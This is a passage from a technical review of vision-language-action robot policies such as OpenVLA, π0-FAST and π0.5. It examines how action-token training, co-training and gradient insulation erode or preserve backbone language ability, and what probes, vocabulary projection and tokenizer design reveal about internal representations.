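Their test suite, VL-Think, keeps the movement simple. A simulated arm has to put a carrot on one of several boards with pictures on them, and the carrot always starts where the arm can grasp it. The instruction names the right board by its colour, shape, symbol or number. OpenVLA succeeds if the carrot ends up on that board. Prismatic can't move an arm, so it gets the opening image and has to answer whether the named board is there and whether it is on the left, in the centre or on the right. The table gives success rates in percent, with uncertainties of 2 to 3 points.

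| What the instruction names | Prismatic | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Public-information sign | 62 | 24 |
| Weather icon | 62 | 32 |
| Arrow direction | 47 | 26 |
| Traffic sign | 48 | 29 |
| Shape | 59 | 40 |
| Laundry symbol | 37 | 30 |
| Odd or even number | 45 | 43 |
| Colour | 69 | 69 |

Prismatic is asked to choose among three positions. If each scene has three boards, a robot choosing at random would succeed a third of the time. OpenVLA does no better than that on signs, icons, arrows and laundry symbols. The small drop for odd and even numbers means little, since even the best vision-language model in the comparison reached only 58%.

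Kachaev and colleagues suggest that colour survived because it helps with control and occurs in the robot data. An instruction to a robot may well single out the red block, but hardly ever a yield sign. If they are right, the action-token loss preserves the words that help predict movements, while the others decay.

Part of the gap could come from the extra step of turning recognition into movement, which only OpenVLA had to take. The colour result weakens this explanation, because OpenVLA reached the right colour as often as Prismatic located it, using the same arm and the same kind of movement as in the other tests. OpenVLA might still recognise a yield sign without using it to guide the arm, which a placement test can't detect. The tested policy also appears to have been trained further on 1,400 simulated demonstrations, which may explain some of the loss.

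Kachaev and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with an added loss that keeps the backbone's image features close to those of a frozen vision model. Success rose to 82% for colours and 48% for shapes, but stayed between 24% and 30% for signs, icons, arrows and laundry symbols. The policy may therefore have lost more of the link between images and their names than of the visual information. Kachaev and colleagues instead blame the narrow training data and a fine-tuning method that limits how much the weights can change.

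Training on FAST tokens does not prevent the backbone from losing its ability to answer in language. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) compared π0-FAST with its base model, PaliGemma. Accuracy fell from 53.8% for PaliGemma to 9.9% for π0-FAST on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, and from 44.4% to 15.5% on questions about the state of objects in robot settings.

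An action-token loss can therefore erode language ability without any help from an action expert, and a stop-gradient offers no protection against this.

### General questions and robot scenes in Wall-OSS-0.5

Wall-OSS-0.5 was trained on action tokens and vision-language data together, with one vision-language example for every nine robot examples. The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* compares the trained model with its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

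| Test | Subject | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| RealWorld VQA | General questions about images | −15.0 |
| ERQA | General questions about images | −5.5 |
| EO-Bench | Understanding robot scenes | +3.9 |
| Where2Place | Where to put an object | +11.0 |
| Embodied Grounding | Locating the object to handle | +21.8 |

The largest gain was on Embodied Grounding, where the base model scored 9.0 and the policy still reached only about 31. X Square Robot built this test from robot trajectories, and the training data included 12 million examples also generated from robot trajectories, many of which involve pointing at or locating objects. Training on similar questions probably explains more of the gain than the action tokens do.

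The developer added the robot-scene examples because, in pilot runs with too few of them, the strong action-token objective substantially lowered scores on questions about typical robot camera images. General captions and questions did not make up for the shortage, so preserving the model's language about robot scenes apparently required training text about those scenes.

The token loss isn't the only possible cause of Wall-OSS-0.5's 15-point drop on general questions, because the flow-matching gradient also reaches the backbone. In the developer's comparison of four training strategies, leaving out the token loss gave no visible advantage in question answering, and blocking the flow-matching gradient gave only a marginal one. But those runs were much shorter than the full training of 400,000 steps, so a difference could still emerge with longer training.

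### Co-training that did not prevent the loss

In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) report a much more severe loss of ability. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-VL-4B on robot trajectories, alone or mixed equally with general questions about images. With robot data alone, Qwen3-VL's score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. With the mixture, scores on POPE and three other benchmarks still fell steeply during training.

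POPE questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would get about half of them right. A score of 0.04% therefore suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. It might still have represented the objects in the picture, but the score doesn't show whether it did.

This result is also not clear evidence against action tokens, because Yu and colleagues do not state which action loss they used in this study. They train their own policies by flow matching alone and let the gradient update the backbone. If they did the same here, the collapse shows that coupled training can damage the backbone even without an action-token loss, and insulation should prevent that kind of damage.

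The failure of the mixture is harder to reconcile with the results for Wall-OSS-0.5, which lost at most 15 points on its five tests with a much smaller share of vision-language data, so the share alone evidently does not decide the outcome. Wall-OSS-0.5 drew on a corpus of 90 million examples, including the 12 million from robot scenes, whereas Yu and colleagues describe their data as general visual questions. The two groups also used different benchmarks, and their action losses may have differed.

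Yu and colleagues address this by keeping two copies of the backbone. One stays frozen, and the other learns control while attending to the frozen copy's keys and values. On a simulated benchmark with Qwen3-VL, average success was 64.5% with this design, compared with 55.2% for a single trainable backbone and 58.8% when both copies were trainable. The second copy therefore accounts for some of the gain, but most of it depended on preserving the original features in one copy.

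### Reworded instructions

*Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (Dalal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests a small version of the full recipe, a policy called "Co-training + KI" that combines web questions, FAST tokens and a stop-gradient. The paper compares it with a frozen backbone and with plain fine-tuning, in which the continuous-action loss alone trains the backbone. It also introduces Anchor-Align, which lets the action gradient into the backbone but adds two losses. One keeps the backbone's hidden states close to those of a frozen copy, and the other trains the backbone to name the direction of the upcoming movement.

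The table gives success rates in percent on altered versions of LIBERO tasks. A light rewording changes "pick up the mug" to "grab the mug". A heavy one may replace "plate" with a description of what a plate is for.

| Policy | Light rewording | Heavy rewording | Objects replaced | Positions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.1 | 85.1 | 89.6 | 2.3 |
| Frozen backbone | 56.0 | 41.5 | 73.4 | 0.0 |
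| Co-training + KI | 53.6 | 61.5 | 92.0 | 0.0 |
| Anchor-Align | 97.0 | 87.2 | 96.2 | 22.6 |

The policy trained with the recipe that should protect language did much worse on new wording than the one trained with plain fine-tuning, which has no such protection. Poor motor skill can't be the main reason, since the first policy succeeded in 92.0% of attempts with unfamiliar versions of the objects.

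Dalal and colleagues suggest that general web questions have little to do with the details of a particular task and may compete with learning them. The frozen backbone's result points to another possible reason. The policy using it succeeded in 89.4% of attempts on the unaltered tasks but only 56.0% after light rewording, even though the backbone's language ability was untouched. A backbone that represents "grab" and "pick up" as related but distinct passes that distinction on to the action network. If the action network has seen only a handful of instructions, it may tie the movement to the exact wording. The co-trained backbone may have the same problem, since Dalal and colleagues found that its internal features were also close to the frozen backbone's.

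The 91.1% for plain fine-tuning doesn't prove understanding either, since the policy may be ignoring the words. Dalal and colleagues saw similar behavior on a real robot with a different backbone and a flow-matching expert. After plain fine-tuning on the instruction to pick up a green mug, the robot still picked up the green mug in 90% of trials when told to take the pink one. With Anchor-Align, the robot picked up the pink mug in every trial but put it on the plate in only 40%.

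Question-answering accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a policy follows instructions. Plain fine-tuning lost 94% of the backbone's accuracy on GQA, a benchmark of questions about objects and their relations, within 10,000 steps, yet the policy handled reworded instructions well. The policy with a frozen backbone handled them badly, even though the backbone kept all of its GQA accuracy.

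Co-training also does not ensure that a correct answer describes the robot's own movement. The model sees different images in the web questions and the robot demonstrations, so no loss requires its words and actions to agree about the same scene. Dalal and colleagues point out that such a model can answer "left" while its action network moves the arm right.

Their result is weak evidence about knowledge insulation at full scale. The backbone had only 0.5 billion parameters, against 3 billion in the original experiments, and fine-tuning changed it only through small added matrices. Training started from a vision-language model with no broad robot experience, lasted 10,000 steps and covered one family of simulated tasks. The action network was a regression head, which predicts the movement in one pass, instead of a flow-matching expert. Dalal and colleagues repeated the training with five random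 seeds for plain fine-tuning and Anchor-Align, but the figures for Co-training + KI appear to come from a single run. The result still matters for developers who adapt a small model to a narrow set of tasks, because it shows that the recipe's three ingredients do not guarantee robust instruction following.

### Erased or masked

A policy that fails at question answering may have lost the knowledge, or may still have it but be unable to express it. Some of π0.5's failed captions suggest the second. In examples from Aissi and colleagues, π0.5 produced fragments such as "Kitchen pan", or repeated a single word such as "Wood", where PaliGemma wrote a full description. Some of the fragments fitted the scene, so π0.5 could still put a little of the scene's content into words.

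Aissi and colleagues tried to restore the lost ability without retraining either model. For each weight matrix, they subtracted PaliGemma's weights from the policy's and split the difference into separate directions, ordered by size. They then built a merged matrix

W = W_base + Σ α_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

where u_k and v_k define direction k, σ_k is the size of the change along it, and α_k is a coefficient between 0 and 1. A coefficient of 0 undoes that part of the robot training and a coefficient of 1 keeps it. Only the coefficients, about 380,000 in all, were open to adjustment. Aissi and colleagues fitted them so that the merged model would caption scenes like PaliGemma and choose actions like the policy.

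Suppose robot training changed a matrix by 5 units along one direction, which spoils the captions, and by 0.5 along another, which controls the grasp. Scaling the first change by a coefficient of 0 and the second by 1 would repair the captions and keep the grasp. A single coefficient of 0.5 for the whole matrix would halve both the damage and the skill.

The table gives results in percent. The LIBERO column averages the three task suites that Aissi and colleagues used.

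| Model | VQAv2 accuracy | LIBERO success |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 9.9 | 80.0 |
| π0-FAST and PaliGemma, equal average | 21.7 | 0 |
| π0-FAST, merged by direction | 28.9 | 71.4 |
| π0.5 | 8.2 | 91.3 |
| π0.5, merged by direction | 48.7 | 90.2 |

Merging restored nearly all of π0.5's question-answering ability with almost no loss in control performance. Averaged across the matrices, the fitted coefficients were 0 for about the 200 largest directions of change and rose towards 0.8 for the smaller ones. The largest changes from robot training had therefore harmed language without being necessary for the LIBERO tasks, and the skill at those tasks was spread over many small changes.

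The experiment shows that one set of weights can support both abilities, so the loss of language is an avoidable side effect of how the policies were trained, at least for these tasks. It doesn't prove that the knowledge had survived inside the policy. Setting a coefficient to 0 restores PaliGemma's original weights along that direction, so the merged model may have regained the knowledge from PaliGemma.

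π0-FAST recovered much less. Aissi and colleagues think this is because it produces words and actions through the same output layer. If they are right, the token loss does more lasting harm to language than a loss that acts through a separate expert, but the two policies also differ in their training data. A direct test of masking would leave the policy's weights alone, bar action tokens from its output and put the same questions again. If the answers improved, competition from the action tokens would explain part of the loss.

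### How much insulation contributes

π0.5's score of 8.2% on VQAv2 is a warning against relying on either form of protection. Its original training included vision-language data, yet it did no better than π0-FAST. Aissi and colleagues do not say whether their π0.5 weights came from insulated training. The high LIBERO scores suggest that the weights had a final round of adaptation to that benchmark, and training on robot data alone at that stage could undo what the earlier mixture had preserved. Unfamiliar prompts might also contribute, since π0.5 learned to write short subtasks for a robot.

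The policies that kept much of their question-answering ability did so mostly because of their training data. The closest thing to a controlled test is the four-way comparison in the *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report*, in which insulation added little when every policy trained on vision-language data. The same was true of the driving rationales that Hancock and colleagues scored.

Insulation probably matters more when the policy is trained without vision-language data. Driess and colleagues found that it helped robots follow instructions in that case, though they did not measure question answering. Even then, insulation does not prevent the kind of damage that the token loss did to OpenVLA and π0-FAST. To separate the effect of insulation from that of the data, a developer would have to train insulated and coupled policies, each with and without vision-language data, and ask all four the same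 questions.

A backbone can keep much of its ability to answer in language without vision-language data or gradient insulation. Anchor-Align used neither and kept about 65% of its backbone's original GQA accuracy, because one of its losses directly penalised changes to the backbone's hidden states.

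## What the backbone's internal features contain

Question-answering and instruction tests show what a policy does, but not how its backbone represents a scene. Researchers have studied these internal representations in two ways. Vocabulary projection examines the trained weights and lists the words that each part of the network promotes. Similarity measures and linear probes use hidden states recorded while the policy processes scenes. Most of these studies examined related designs rather than gradient-insulated policies themselves, so interpreting their results requires knowing which training signal shaped each model.

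### Vocabulary projection

After attention, each layer passes the hidden state at every position through a feed-forward block. With input x, the block's output is a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = Σ f_i(x) w_i

Each vector w_i is fixed after training and has as many entries as a hidden state. Researchers call these value vectors, although they are unrelated to the values in attention. The activation f_i(x) depends on the input and determines how much of w_i the block adds. The language model in π0 has 16,384 value vectors in each of its 18 layers, or 294,912 in total.

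The network adds the block's output to the hidden state and, after the last layer, scores each vocabulary entry v by h · u_v. If later layers leave the contribution of w_i unchanged, it adds f_i(x) (w_i · u_v) to the score of v. Vocabulary projection computes w_i · u_v for every entry and lists the entries with the largest values.

Suppose the output vectors are (1, 0) for "slow", (−1, 0) for "fast" and (0, 1) for an action token. A value vector (2, 0.5) then scores 2 for "slow", −2 for "fast" and 0.5 for the action token, so it promotes "slow". With an activation of 3, it raises the score of "slow" by 6 and the score of the action token by 1.5.

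Activations in these models can also be negative, in which case the same vector promotes "fast". The method is least reliable in early layers, where many later layers can still transform the contribution. It also can't be used to label a motor code that matches neither a word nor an action token. Such a code would appear as a list of unrelated tokens.

### Word patterns before and after robot training

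In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) compared PaliGemma with a robot policy built on it. They drew 10 value vectors at random from each layer of each model and looked for a common pattern in at least 4 of each vector's top 30 tokens. They called a pattern semantic if it concerned meaning and non-semantic if a shallow rule explained it, such as shared first letters. Each kind occurred at a similar rate in the two models. In the robot policy, one vector in layer 15 promotes "tough", "strength" and "strongest", and one in layer 18 promotes first names such as "javier" and "ricardo".

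The paper labels this policy π0, but one of its example vectors promotes a list of action tokens, which the flow-matching π0 does not use. The paper also uses the name π0 for π0-FAST in its robot experiments, so the policy was probably π0-FAST. The models behind each result are:

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Similar rates of word patterns | PaliGemma and "π0", probably π0-FAST |
| Action tokens in every layer | OpenVLA and "π0", probably π0-FAST |
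| Fine-tuning mostly changes action tokens | π0-FAST before and after fine-tuning on DROID |
| "Slow" and "fast" vectors affect movement | OpenVLA in simulation, π0-FAST on a real arm |

If the policy was π0-FAST, the comparison is the closest available evidence of how the action-token loss changes a backbone's weights, because π0-FAST was trained on robot data with that loss alone. However, π0-FAST has no action expert, so it is not an insulated policy.

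The sample contains 180 vectors per model. If about half of them show a pattern, the difference between the two models' rates has a 95% margin of roughly 10 points. That margin is narrow enough to rule out a general collapse of word structure, but a drop from 50% to 43% could go undetected. For a single layer, the margin is over 40 points. The sample is also too small to find rare features reliably. If 1% of the value vectors had become motor codes, there would be about 2,900 of them, and a sample of 180 would include none of them about one time in six.

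Under the scoring rules, a vector that promotes only action tokens counts as having a non-semantic pattern, so only the semantic rate is evidence about language. When a vector has several patterns, the one with the highest-ranked token determines its class, so a vector can count as semantic because of "slow" even if action tokens fill much of the rest of its list.

The fact that a pattern survived also doesn't show that the policy uses it. First names don't help a robot clear a table, so the vector that promotes "javier" probably survived because little in robot training would change it.

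### Action tokens in every layer

Häon and colleagues also counted how many of each value vector's top 100 tokens were action tokens. In both policies, the share was at least a few percent in every layer and highest in the last layer. Action tokens make up less than 1% of either vocabulary, so they appear more often than expected by chance. Häon and colleagues conclude that the policies mix task concepts with action prediction from the earliest layers onwards.

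For π0-FAST, some of these tokens may be left over from PaliGemma. The first 1,024 action tokens in π0-FAST occupy vocabulary entries that PaliGemma used for image coordinates, in reverse order. Ten action tokens top the list for the example vector from layer 1, and eight of them are numbered between 684 and 719. If these are FAST's own numbers, those entries used to represent coordinates 304 to 339, a narrow band about a third of the way along an image axis. The other two, 305 and 334, correspond to a band at the same distance from the opposite edge.

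Neighbouring coordinate tokens describe neighbouring places, whereas byte-pair encoding gives neighbouring numbers to tokens with no particular relation in meaning. This vector therefore looks more like an old feature for image position than a new motor code. One example can't show how common such leftover features are. The explanation also doesn't apply to OpenVLA, whose action tokens replaced rarely used text tokens. Counting the same vocabulary entries in the two base models would show how much robot training added.

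The peak in the last layer matters little to an action expert that reads keys and values. Each layer computes its keys and values before its feed-forward block runs, so the output of the last feed-forward block never enters the cache and affects only next-token prediction.

Häon and colleagues state in their introduction that robot training rewired fewer than 25% of feed-forward neurons for action prediction, with each neuron corresponding to one value vector. They do not explain how they got this figure or what counts as rewired. Even if it is right, a quarter of the value vectors in π0-FAST is about 74,000, which is enough to hold many motor codes.

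Häon and colleagues compared how often each token appeared among the value vectors' top 100 tokens in π0-FAST before and after fine-tuning for a particular robot on DROID. Nearly all the most significant changes involved action tokens. Their distribution was fairly even before fine-tuning and became concentrated on some tokens afterwards. The 200 most common tokens in DROID's instructions became more frequent by a factor of 1.2 on average. The action-token loss did not train the model to produce those words, but their use as input may have helped preserve them.

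### Changing speed through word-like vectors

Häon and colleagues tested whether word-like vectors still influence movement by fixing their activations while the policy ran. In OpenVLA, activating "fast" vectors moved the simulated gripper 28% further on average than activating "slow" vectors. They then fine-tuned π0-FAST on demonstrations that varied in speed but whose instructions didn't mention it. Activating six vectors for "slow" and "safe" reduced the speed of its predicted movements, while vectors for "fast" and "risk" had little effect, as did random vectors. Adding the words to the prompt worked less well than activating the vectors. This is causal evidence that some word-like features still affect movement after training on action tokens. But one of the "slow" vectors had four action tokens among its top ten, so part of the effect may not have come from the word's meaning. The intervention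 apparently also acted at the positions of the action tokens, so the result doesn't show that an expert reading only the prefix would respond the same way.

### Measuring change in hidden states

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, measures whether two models arrange the same inputs in similar ways. Let each row of X be the original model's hidden state for one input, and each row of Y the trained model's. After subtracting each column's average,

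CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Rotating all the hidden states or scaling them by the same factor doesn't change it, so a model can move its features to other directions and still score 1.

A linear probe tests how well a weighted sum of a hidden state's entries predicts a quantity, such as the robot's next command. Its score is often given as R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

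Take four scenes with a red or green cup on the left or right. The original model has one feature for colour and one for side, each equal to +1 or −1. Suppose the demonstrations use a wide elbow swing for a red cup on the left or a green cup on the right, and a narrow swing otherwise. Training could change the features in several ways:

| Features after training | CKA with original | Side readable by linear probe | Swing readable by linear probe |
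|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and side, in swapped directions | 1.00 | Yes | No |
| Colour only | 0.71 | No | No |
| Colour, side and a weak swing feature (size 0.3) | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| Colour, side and a strong swing feature (size 3) | 0.16 | Yes | Yes |

A weak motor code barely changes CKA, so a high CKA does not rule one out. A strong motor code can reduce CKA to 0.16 without removing any information about colour or side, so a low CKA does not prove that language-readable features have been lost.

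### Similarity and action decodability by training method

Dalal and colleagues applied both measures to the small policies from the instruction tests in the previous section. They used CKA to compare each trained backbone with the original vision-language model at text positions. For the action probe, they averaged the hidden states over all token positions and fitted a regularised linear model at each layer to predict the robot's seven action values, each divided into 256 bins.

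| Training method | Similarity of text-token states (CKA) | Action decodability (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 1, by construction | No information gained |
| "Co-trained" policy | Similar to frozen | Similar to frozen |
| Plain fine-tuning | Down to 0.34 in the last layer | Lower than Anchor-Align |
| Anchor-Align | 0.91 | Peak of 0.60 at layer 22 of 24 |

In plain fine-tuning, similarity fell with depth and was lowest near the output, where the model forms the words of its answer. This suggests that a real change in the hidden states accompanied the collapse in question answering. Penalising such changes without any direction-word training kept the average CKA at 0.95.

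Anchor-Align's R² of 0.60 means the probe's squared error was 40% of what it would have been if it had always guessed the average action. The backbone therefore gained movement information that a linear model could decode, while its text states stayed close to the original. This shows that the two are compatible, at least in a small policy trained on direction words.

The entry for the "co-trained" policy is the most relevant to the action-token loss. If its backbone had been trained with FAST tokens and its hidden states still contained no more readable action information than a frozen backbone's, that would be evidence against the simple claim that the token loss puts motor codes in the backbone.

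### Whether the co-trained policy learned FAST tokens

Dalal and colleagues do not say which of their policies is "the co-trained VLA" in this analysis. It is probably Co-training + KI, the only co-trained policy they built on the same small backbone. They currently describe that policy as using FAST tokens, a stop-gradient and web questions, which would make it a gradient-insulated policy trained with a discrete action-token loss.

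An earlier draft, *Training VLAs with Vision-Language Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (Dalal, Patel and colleagues), casts some doubt on this. Its description of the same baseline mentions the stop-gradient and the web questions but not FAST tokens. The draft already reports an analysis of action decodability, so the probed model could date from before the token loss was added. Versions of the paper also give different average success rates for Co-training + KI on LIBERO-Plus, 57.1% and 72.4%, which suggests more than one training run.

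If the probed model was trained without the token loss, its low decodability is expected, because an insulated backbone without action tokens learns nothing from robot actions. If it was trained with the loss, the result is evidence against motor codes that are strong, linear and spread widely over the prefix. It is less informative about weaker or more local codes because the probe averages across positions.

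The policy's input includes 512 image patches, so averaging over positions reduces a code at a single position to less than 1/512 of its original strength. The probe's regularisation discourages the large weights needed to recover it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) cites a study of five robot policies in which Grant and colleagues found that averaging over positions destroyed information critical to the action.

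The average may also favour the other policies. In this architecture, the backbone processes learned action queries, which collect information for the action network. If "all token positions" includes these queries, they could account for part of Anchor-Align's high R². The CKA figures cover only text, so the two measurements may not describe the same hidden states.

### A probe at the last instruction token

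In another test, Dalal and colleagues avoided averaging. They took the last layer's hidden state at the final instruction token, immediately before action prediction, and trained a linear classifier on it to choose among six directions of movement. They used 8,000 samples from LIBERO's Spatial suite for training, and tested the classifier on 1,500 samples from that suite and 1,500 from the Object suite. The table gives accuracy in percent.

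| Backbone | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 43.8 | 22.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 86.0 | 21.4 |
| Anchoring without direction words | 70.7 | 28.5 |
| Anchor-Align | 94.4 | 30.3 |

If the six directions were equally common, random guessing would be right 17% of the time. The frozen backbone, which had never learned from robot actions, was right 43.8% of the time on familiar scenes, so accuracy there is evidence of a motor code only if it exceeds 43.8%.

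Plain fine-tuning beat it by 42 points without any action-token loss, so the gradient from a continuous action loss can also make direction easy to read from the features. The gain disappeared on the Object suite. Either the features were tied to the training scenes, or the classifier relied on a relation between features and directions that held only in those scenes.

An insulated backbone would predict its first action token at this position, so this is the most likely place in the prefix to find a motor code. However, the four backbones tested did not include Co-training + KI.

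Dalal and colleagues asked Co-training + KI in words which way the robot would move next. Its answer matched the direction of its own action on 14.3% of observations, slightly below the 17% expected from random answers if all directions were equally common. The backbone's answers did not reflect whatever information the action network used to choose a direction. The backbone may have held this information in a motor code, but it may equally have lacked it, leaving the action network to compute the direction from the scene.

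### Why the methods can disagree

Häon and colleagues found word patterns intact in a model that was probably π0-FAST, but Aissi and colleagues found that π0-FAST had lost most of its question-answering ability. Kachaev and colleagues probed the hidden states of OpenVLA, which also learned only from action tokens, and found that its visual representations had degraded.

These results are compatible because vocabulary projection shows which words a value vector promotes, but not when the network activates it. For example, a value vector might promote "cup" both before and after robot training. If training changes the weights that compute its activation, the vector may no longer activate when a cup is in view. Projection would still link the vector to "cup", even though a probe of the hidden state would detect less information about cups.

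Projection also doesn't show which positions use a value vector, because the backbone applies the same weights at every position. A vector that promotes an action token may be active only at action-token positions, which the expert of an insulated policy can't read. Häon and colleagues would count that vector, but a probe restricted to the prefix wouldn't detect it. A model could therefore have vectors that promote action tokens throughout its weights, even if action tokens are hard to decode from its prefix. This is the pattern to expect if the prefix stores facts about the scene and later positions turn them into FAST tokens.

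A linear probe can also miss information that the expert can use. In the cup example, the elbow swing depends on the combination of colour and side, so no weighted sum of the two features predicts it, but a small nonlinear network could easily compute it. In tests by Dalal and colleagues, the policy with a frozen backbone succeeded in 84.5% to 89.6% of attempts on each of the four standard LIBERO suites, even though its backbone was never trained on robot data. Its action network evidently computed the movements from features the backbone already had.

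A nonlinear probe would detect more, but if it predicts the elbow swing correctly, it might have found a motor code or calculated the swing itself from colour and side. An experimenter could distinguish these by giving the same probe only the scene facts and testing whether adding the hidden states improves its predictions.

### Where instructions affect the action expert in π0.5

A word feature, however readable, matters for control only if it reaches the expert and changes the movement. Wulff and Cangelosi tested this in π0.5 with 10,000 time steps sampled from LIBERO demonstrations. They altered the instruction, for example by replacing a word with a synonym, reversing a direction, naming an absent object or deleting the text, and measured the effect on the flow-matching loss.

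Their direct method was activation patching. They ran the model once with the original instruction and once with the altered one, then repeated the altered run with one layer's activations in the expert replaced by those from the original run. The effect of that layer is

loss with the replacement − loss without it

If the altered instruction gives a loss of 0.50 and the replacement lowers it to 0.40, the effect is −0.10. This means the layer contains instruction information that helps predict the demonstrated movement. Measuring the effects this way takes a separate run for every layer, so Wulff and Cangelosi also used attribution patching, which estimates them from a gradient.

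By these estimates, language mainly affected π0.5's expert in its earliest layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12. Reversing directions had the largest effect. Changing verbs mattered slightly more than changing nouns, and naming an object absent from the scene had little effect.

For π0.5, however, the estimates predicted the direct measurements poorly, with a correlation of only 0.089 across the layers and alterations tested both ways. For reversed directions, the estimates implied that restoring the correct direction would slightly increase the loss, but direct measurement by activation patching showed a clear reduction at layers 2, 3, 5 and 14. The direct measurements still found strong effects in early layers, so that finding does not depend on the estimates.

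The layers where these effects appear suggest what form the information takes, because each expert layer reads the backbone's keys and values at the same depth. By layers 2 and 3, the backbone has done little processing of the word "left", so the expert's sensitivity to direction there fits a word-like feature better than an elaborate motor code. The effect at layer 14 could come from either. Wulff and Cangelosi changed activations only in the expert, so their experiment does not identify the backbone feature responsible.

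The instruction may still have little influence on the task the robot completes. According to Wulff and Cangelosi, Grant and colleagues found that fine-tuned policies given the visual activations from a normal run behaved almost identically without an instruction. LIBERO's scenes often make the task obvious, which would also explain why it mattered so little when the instruction named absent objects.

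The π0.5 weights in this study had been fine-tuned on LIBERO, possibly with the expert's gradient reaching the backbone, so the results don't isolate the effect of the action-token loss. The loss also compares every prediction with the original demonstration, so if the experimenters changed "left" to "right", it would penalise a policy that correctly obeyed "right" just as it would penalise one that misunderstood the word.

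## How the choice of action tokenizer changes what the backbone learns

In an insulated policy, robot actions train the backbone only through the tokens that describe them. If a tokenizer gives two different movements the same tokens, the backbone cannot learn the difference between them through the action-token loss. *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) describes an insulated policy in which any tokenizer that maps action chunks to discrete symbols could supply the targets. This is possible because at run time the policy discards the backbone's token predictions and the expert works from the cache. A developer can therefore choose tokens for what the backbone learns from them, even if they would make poor commands. In *CAC-VLA* (2026), by contrast, the expert receives the action codes that the backbone predicts, so the tokenizer also shapes the expert's input.

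### Information from the scene and from earlier tokens

*ActionCodec* splits the information that helps predict a token c_k into two parts:

I(c_k; V, L, c_<k) = I(c_k; V, L) + I(c_k; c_<k | V, L)

V stands for the images, L for the instruction and c_<k for the earlier tokens of the same chunk. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. The first term is the information that the images and the instruction give about the token. The second, which the paper calls residual grammar, is the additional information that the earlier tokens give once the images and the instruction are known.

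Suppose a cup is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the demonstrator is equally likely to reach for it slowly or quickly, for no visible reason. The first token encodes the side and the speed, and the second encodes the speed again. The image shows the side but not the speed, so it provides one of the first token's two bits. For the second token, the first term is zero because the image gives no information about the speed, and the second term is one bit because the first token determines the second completely. The backbone can predict the second token by copying the speed from the first, at a position that the expert can't attend to. Across both tokens, the backbone needs the image only for the side.

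The split is less clear when the earlier tokens share information with the images and the instruction. If the second token repeated the side instead of giving the speed, its first term would be one bit and its second term zero, even though the backbone could still copy the side from the first token. I(c_k; V, L | c_<k) measures the information that the images and the instruction add beyond the earlier tokens. By the chain rule, summing this quantity over a chunk gives I(C; V, L), the information that the whole token sequence C shares with the images and the instruction. The sum counts the side only once, even if several tokens repeat it.

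If a tokenizer takes only the action chunk as input, this sum cannot exceed the information that the chunk shares with the scene. One such tokenizer can still preserve more of that information than another, or encode it in a form that the backbone learns more easily.

*ActionCodec* does not estimate either term of its split, which would require the unknown joint distribution of tokens, images, instructions and earlier tokens, so its evidence is indirect. When the tokenizer was trained to match movements to their instructions, the policy's attention just before the first action token went to the objects relevant to the instruction. Training the tokenizer to match each action chunk to its neighbour in time led the policy to attend instead to patterns specific to the demonstrations, such as particular grasp points. These attention maps are only examples, but they suggest that the choice of tokenizer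 affects which parts of an image the backbone uses.

### Tokens that change when the movement barely does

Even a perfect model has a loss of at least H(C | V, L), the uncertainty that remains about the tokens when the scene is known. A tokenizer that gives nearly identical movements different tokens raises this minimum, and the added loss teaches the backbone nothing about the scene.

*ActionCodec* measures stability by the overlap rate, the share of token positions that stay the same when the chunk starts one time step later. On LIBERO, the rate is 19% for FAST and 72% for the paper's own learned tokenizer. To test whether stability matters, the paper compares three learned tokenizers with the same vocabulary size and the same number of tokens per chunk. After 500 training steps on one LIBERO suite, policies using them succeeded as follows:

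| Overlap rate | Reconstruction error | Success after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0.020 | 8.2% |
| 40% | 0.029 | 12.4% |
| 70% | 0.028 | 33.4% |

The most stable tokenizer reproduced movements less accurately than the least stable one, so greater precision does not explain the faster learning.

Kang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *X-Tokenizer*, found a related weakness in FAST by adding slight noise to recorded movements. At the highest noise level, turning the new tokens back into the old ones took 1.45 edits per original token for FAST, 0.60 for binning and 0.53 for their own tokenizer. In FAST, a small change in one integer can break a byte-pair merge and regroup the integers around it.

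### Verb information in robot movements

One part of the information that tokens share with an instruction is its verb. Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Reconstruction*, measured it on BridgeV2, a collection of movements that people steered on a real robot arm and described in their own words. The analysis covers 27,271 episodes and 17 verbs, such as "fold", "sweep" and "push". Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to name the verb from the arm's trajectory and computed

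I(verb; trajectory) = H(verb) − H(verb | trajectory)

The first term on the right, 2.72 bits, is the uncertainty about the verb when only the verb frequencies are known. The transformer's average cross-entropy on held-out episodes, about 1.46 bits, estimates the second term. The difference, 1.26 bits, is a cautious estimate because a better classifier could lower the cross-entropy.

Much of the same information is visible in the outcome. The classifier obtained 1.48 bits from the first and last camera frames alone and 1.54 bits with the trajectory added, so only about 0.06 bits were specific to how the arm moved.

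A policy, however, has to predict the movement before the outcome is available, and its instruction includes the verb. Because mutual information is symmetric, a trajectory that carries 1.26 bits of information about the verb is also 1.26 bits easier to predict when the verb is given. The more of this information the tokens keep, the more the backbone can lower its loss by using the verb. The 1.26-bit figure applies to whole episodes, and a single one-second chunk may contain much less.

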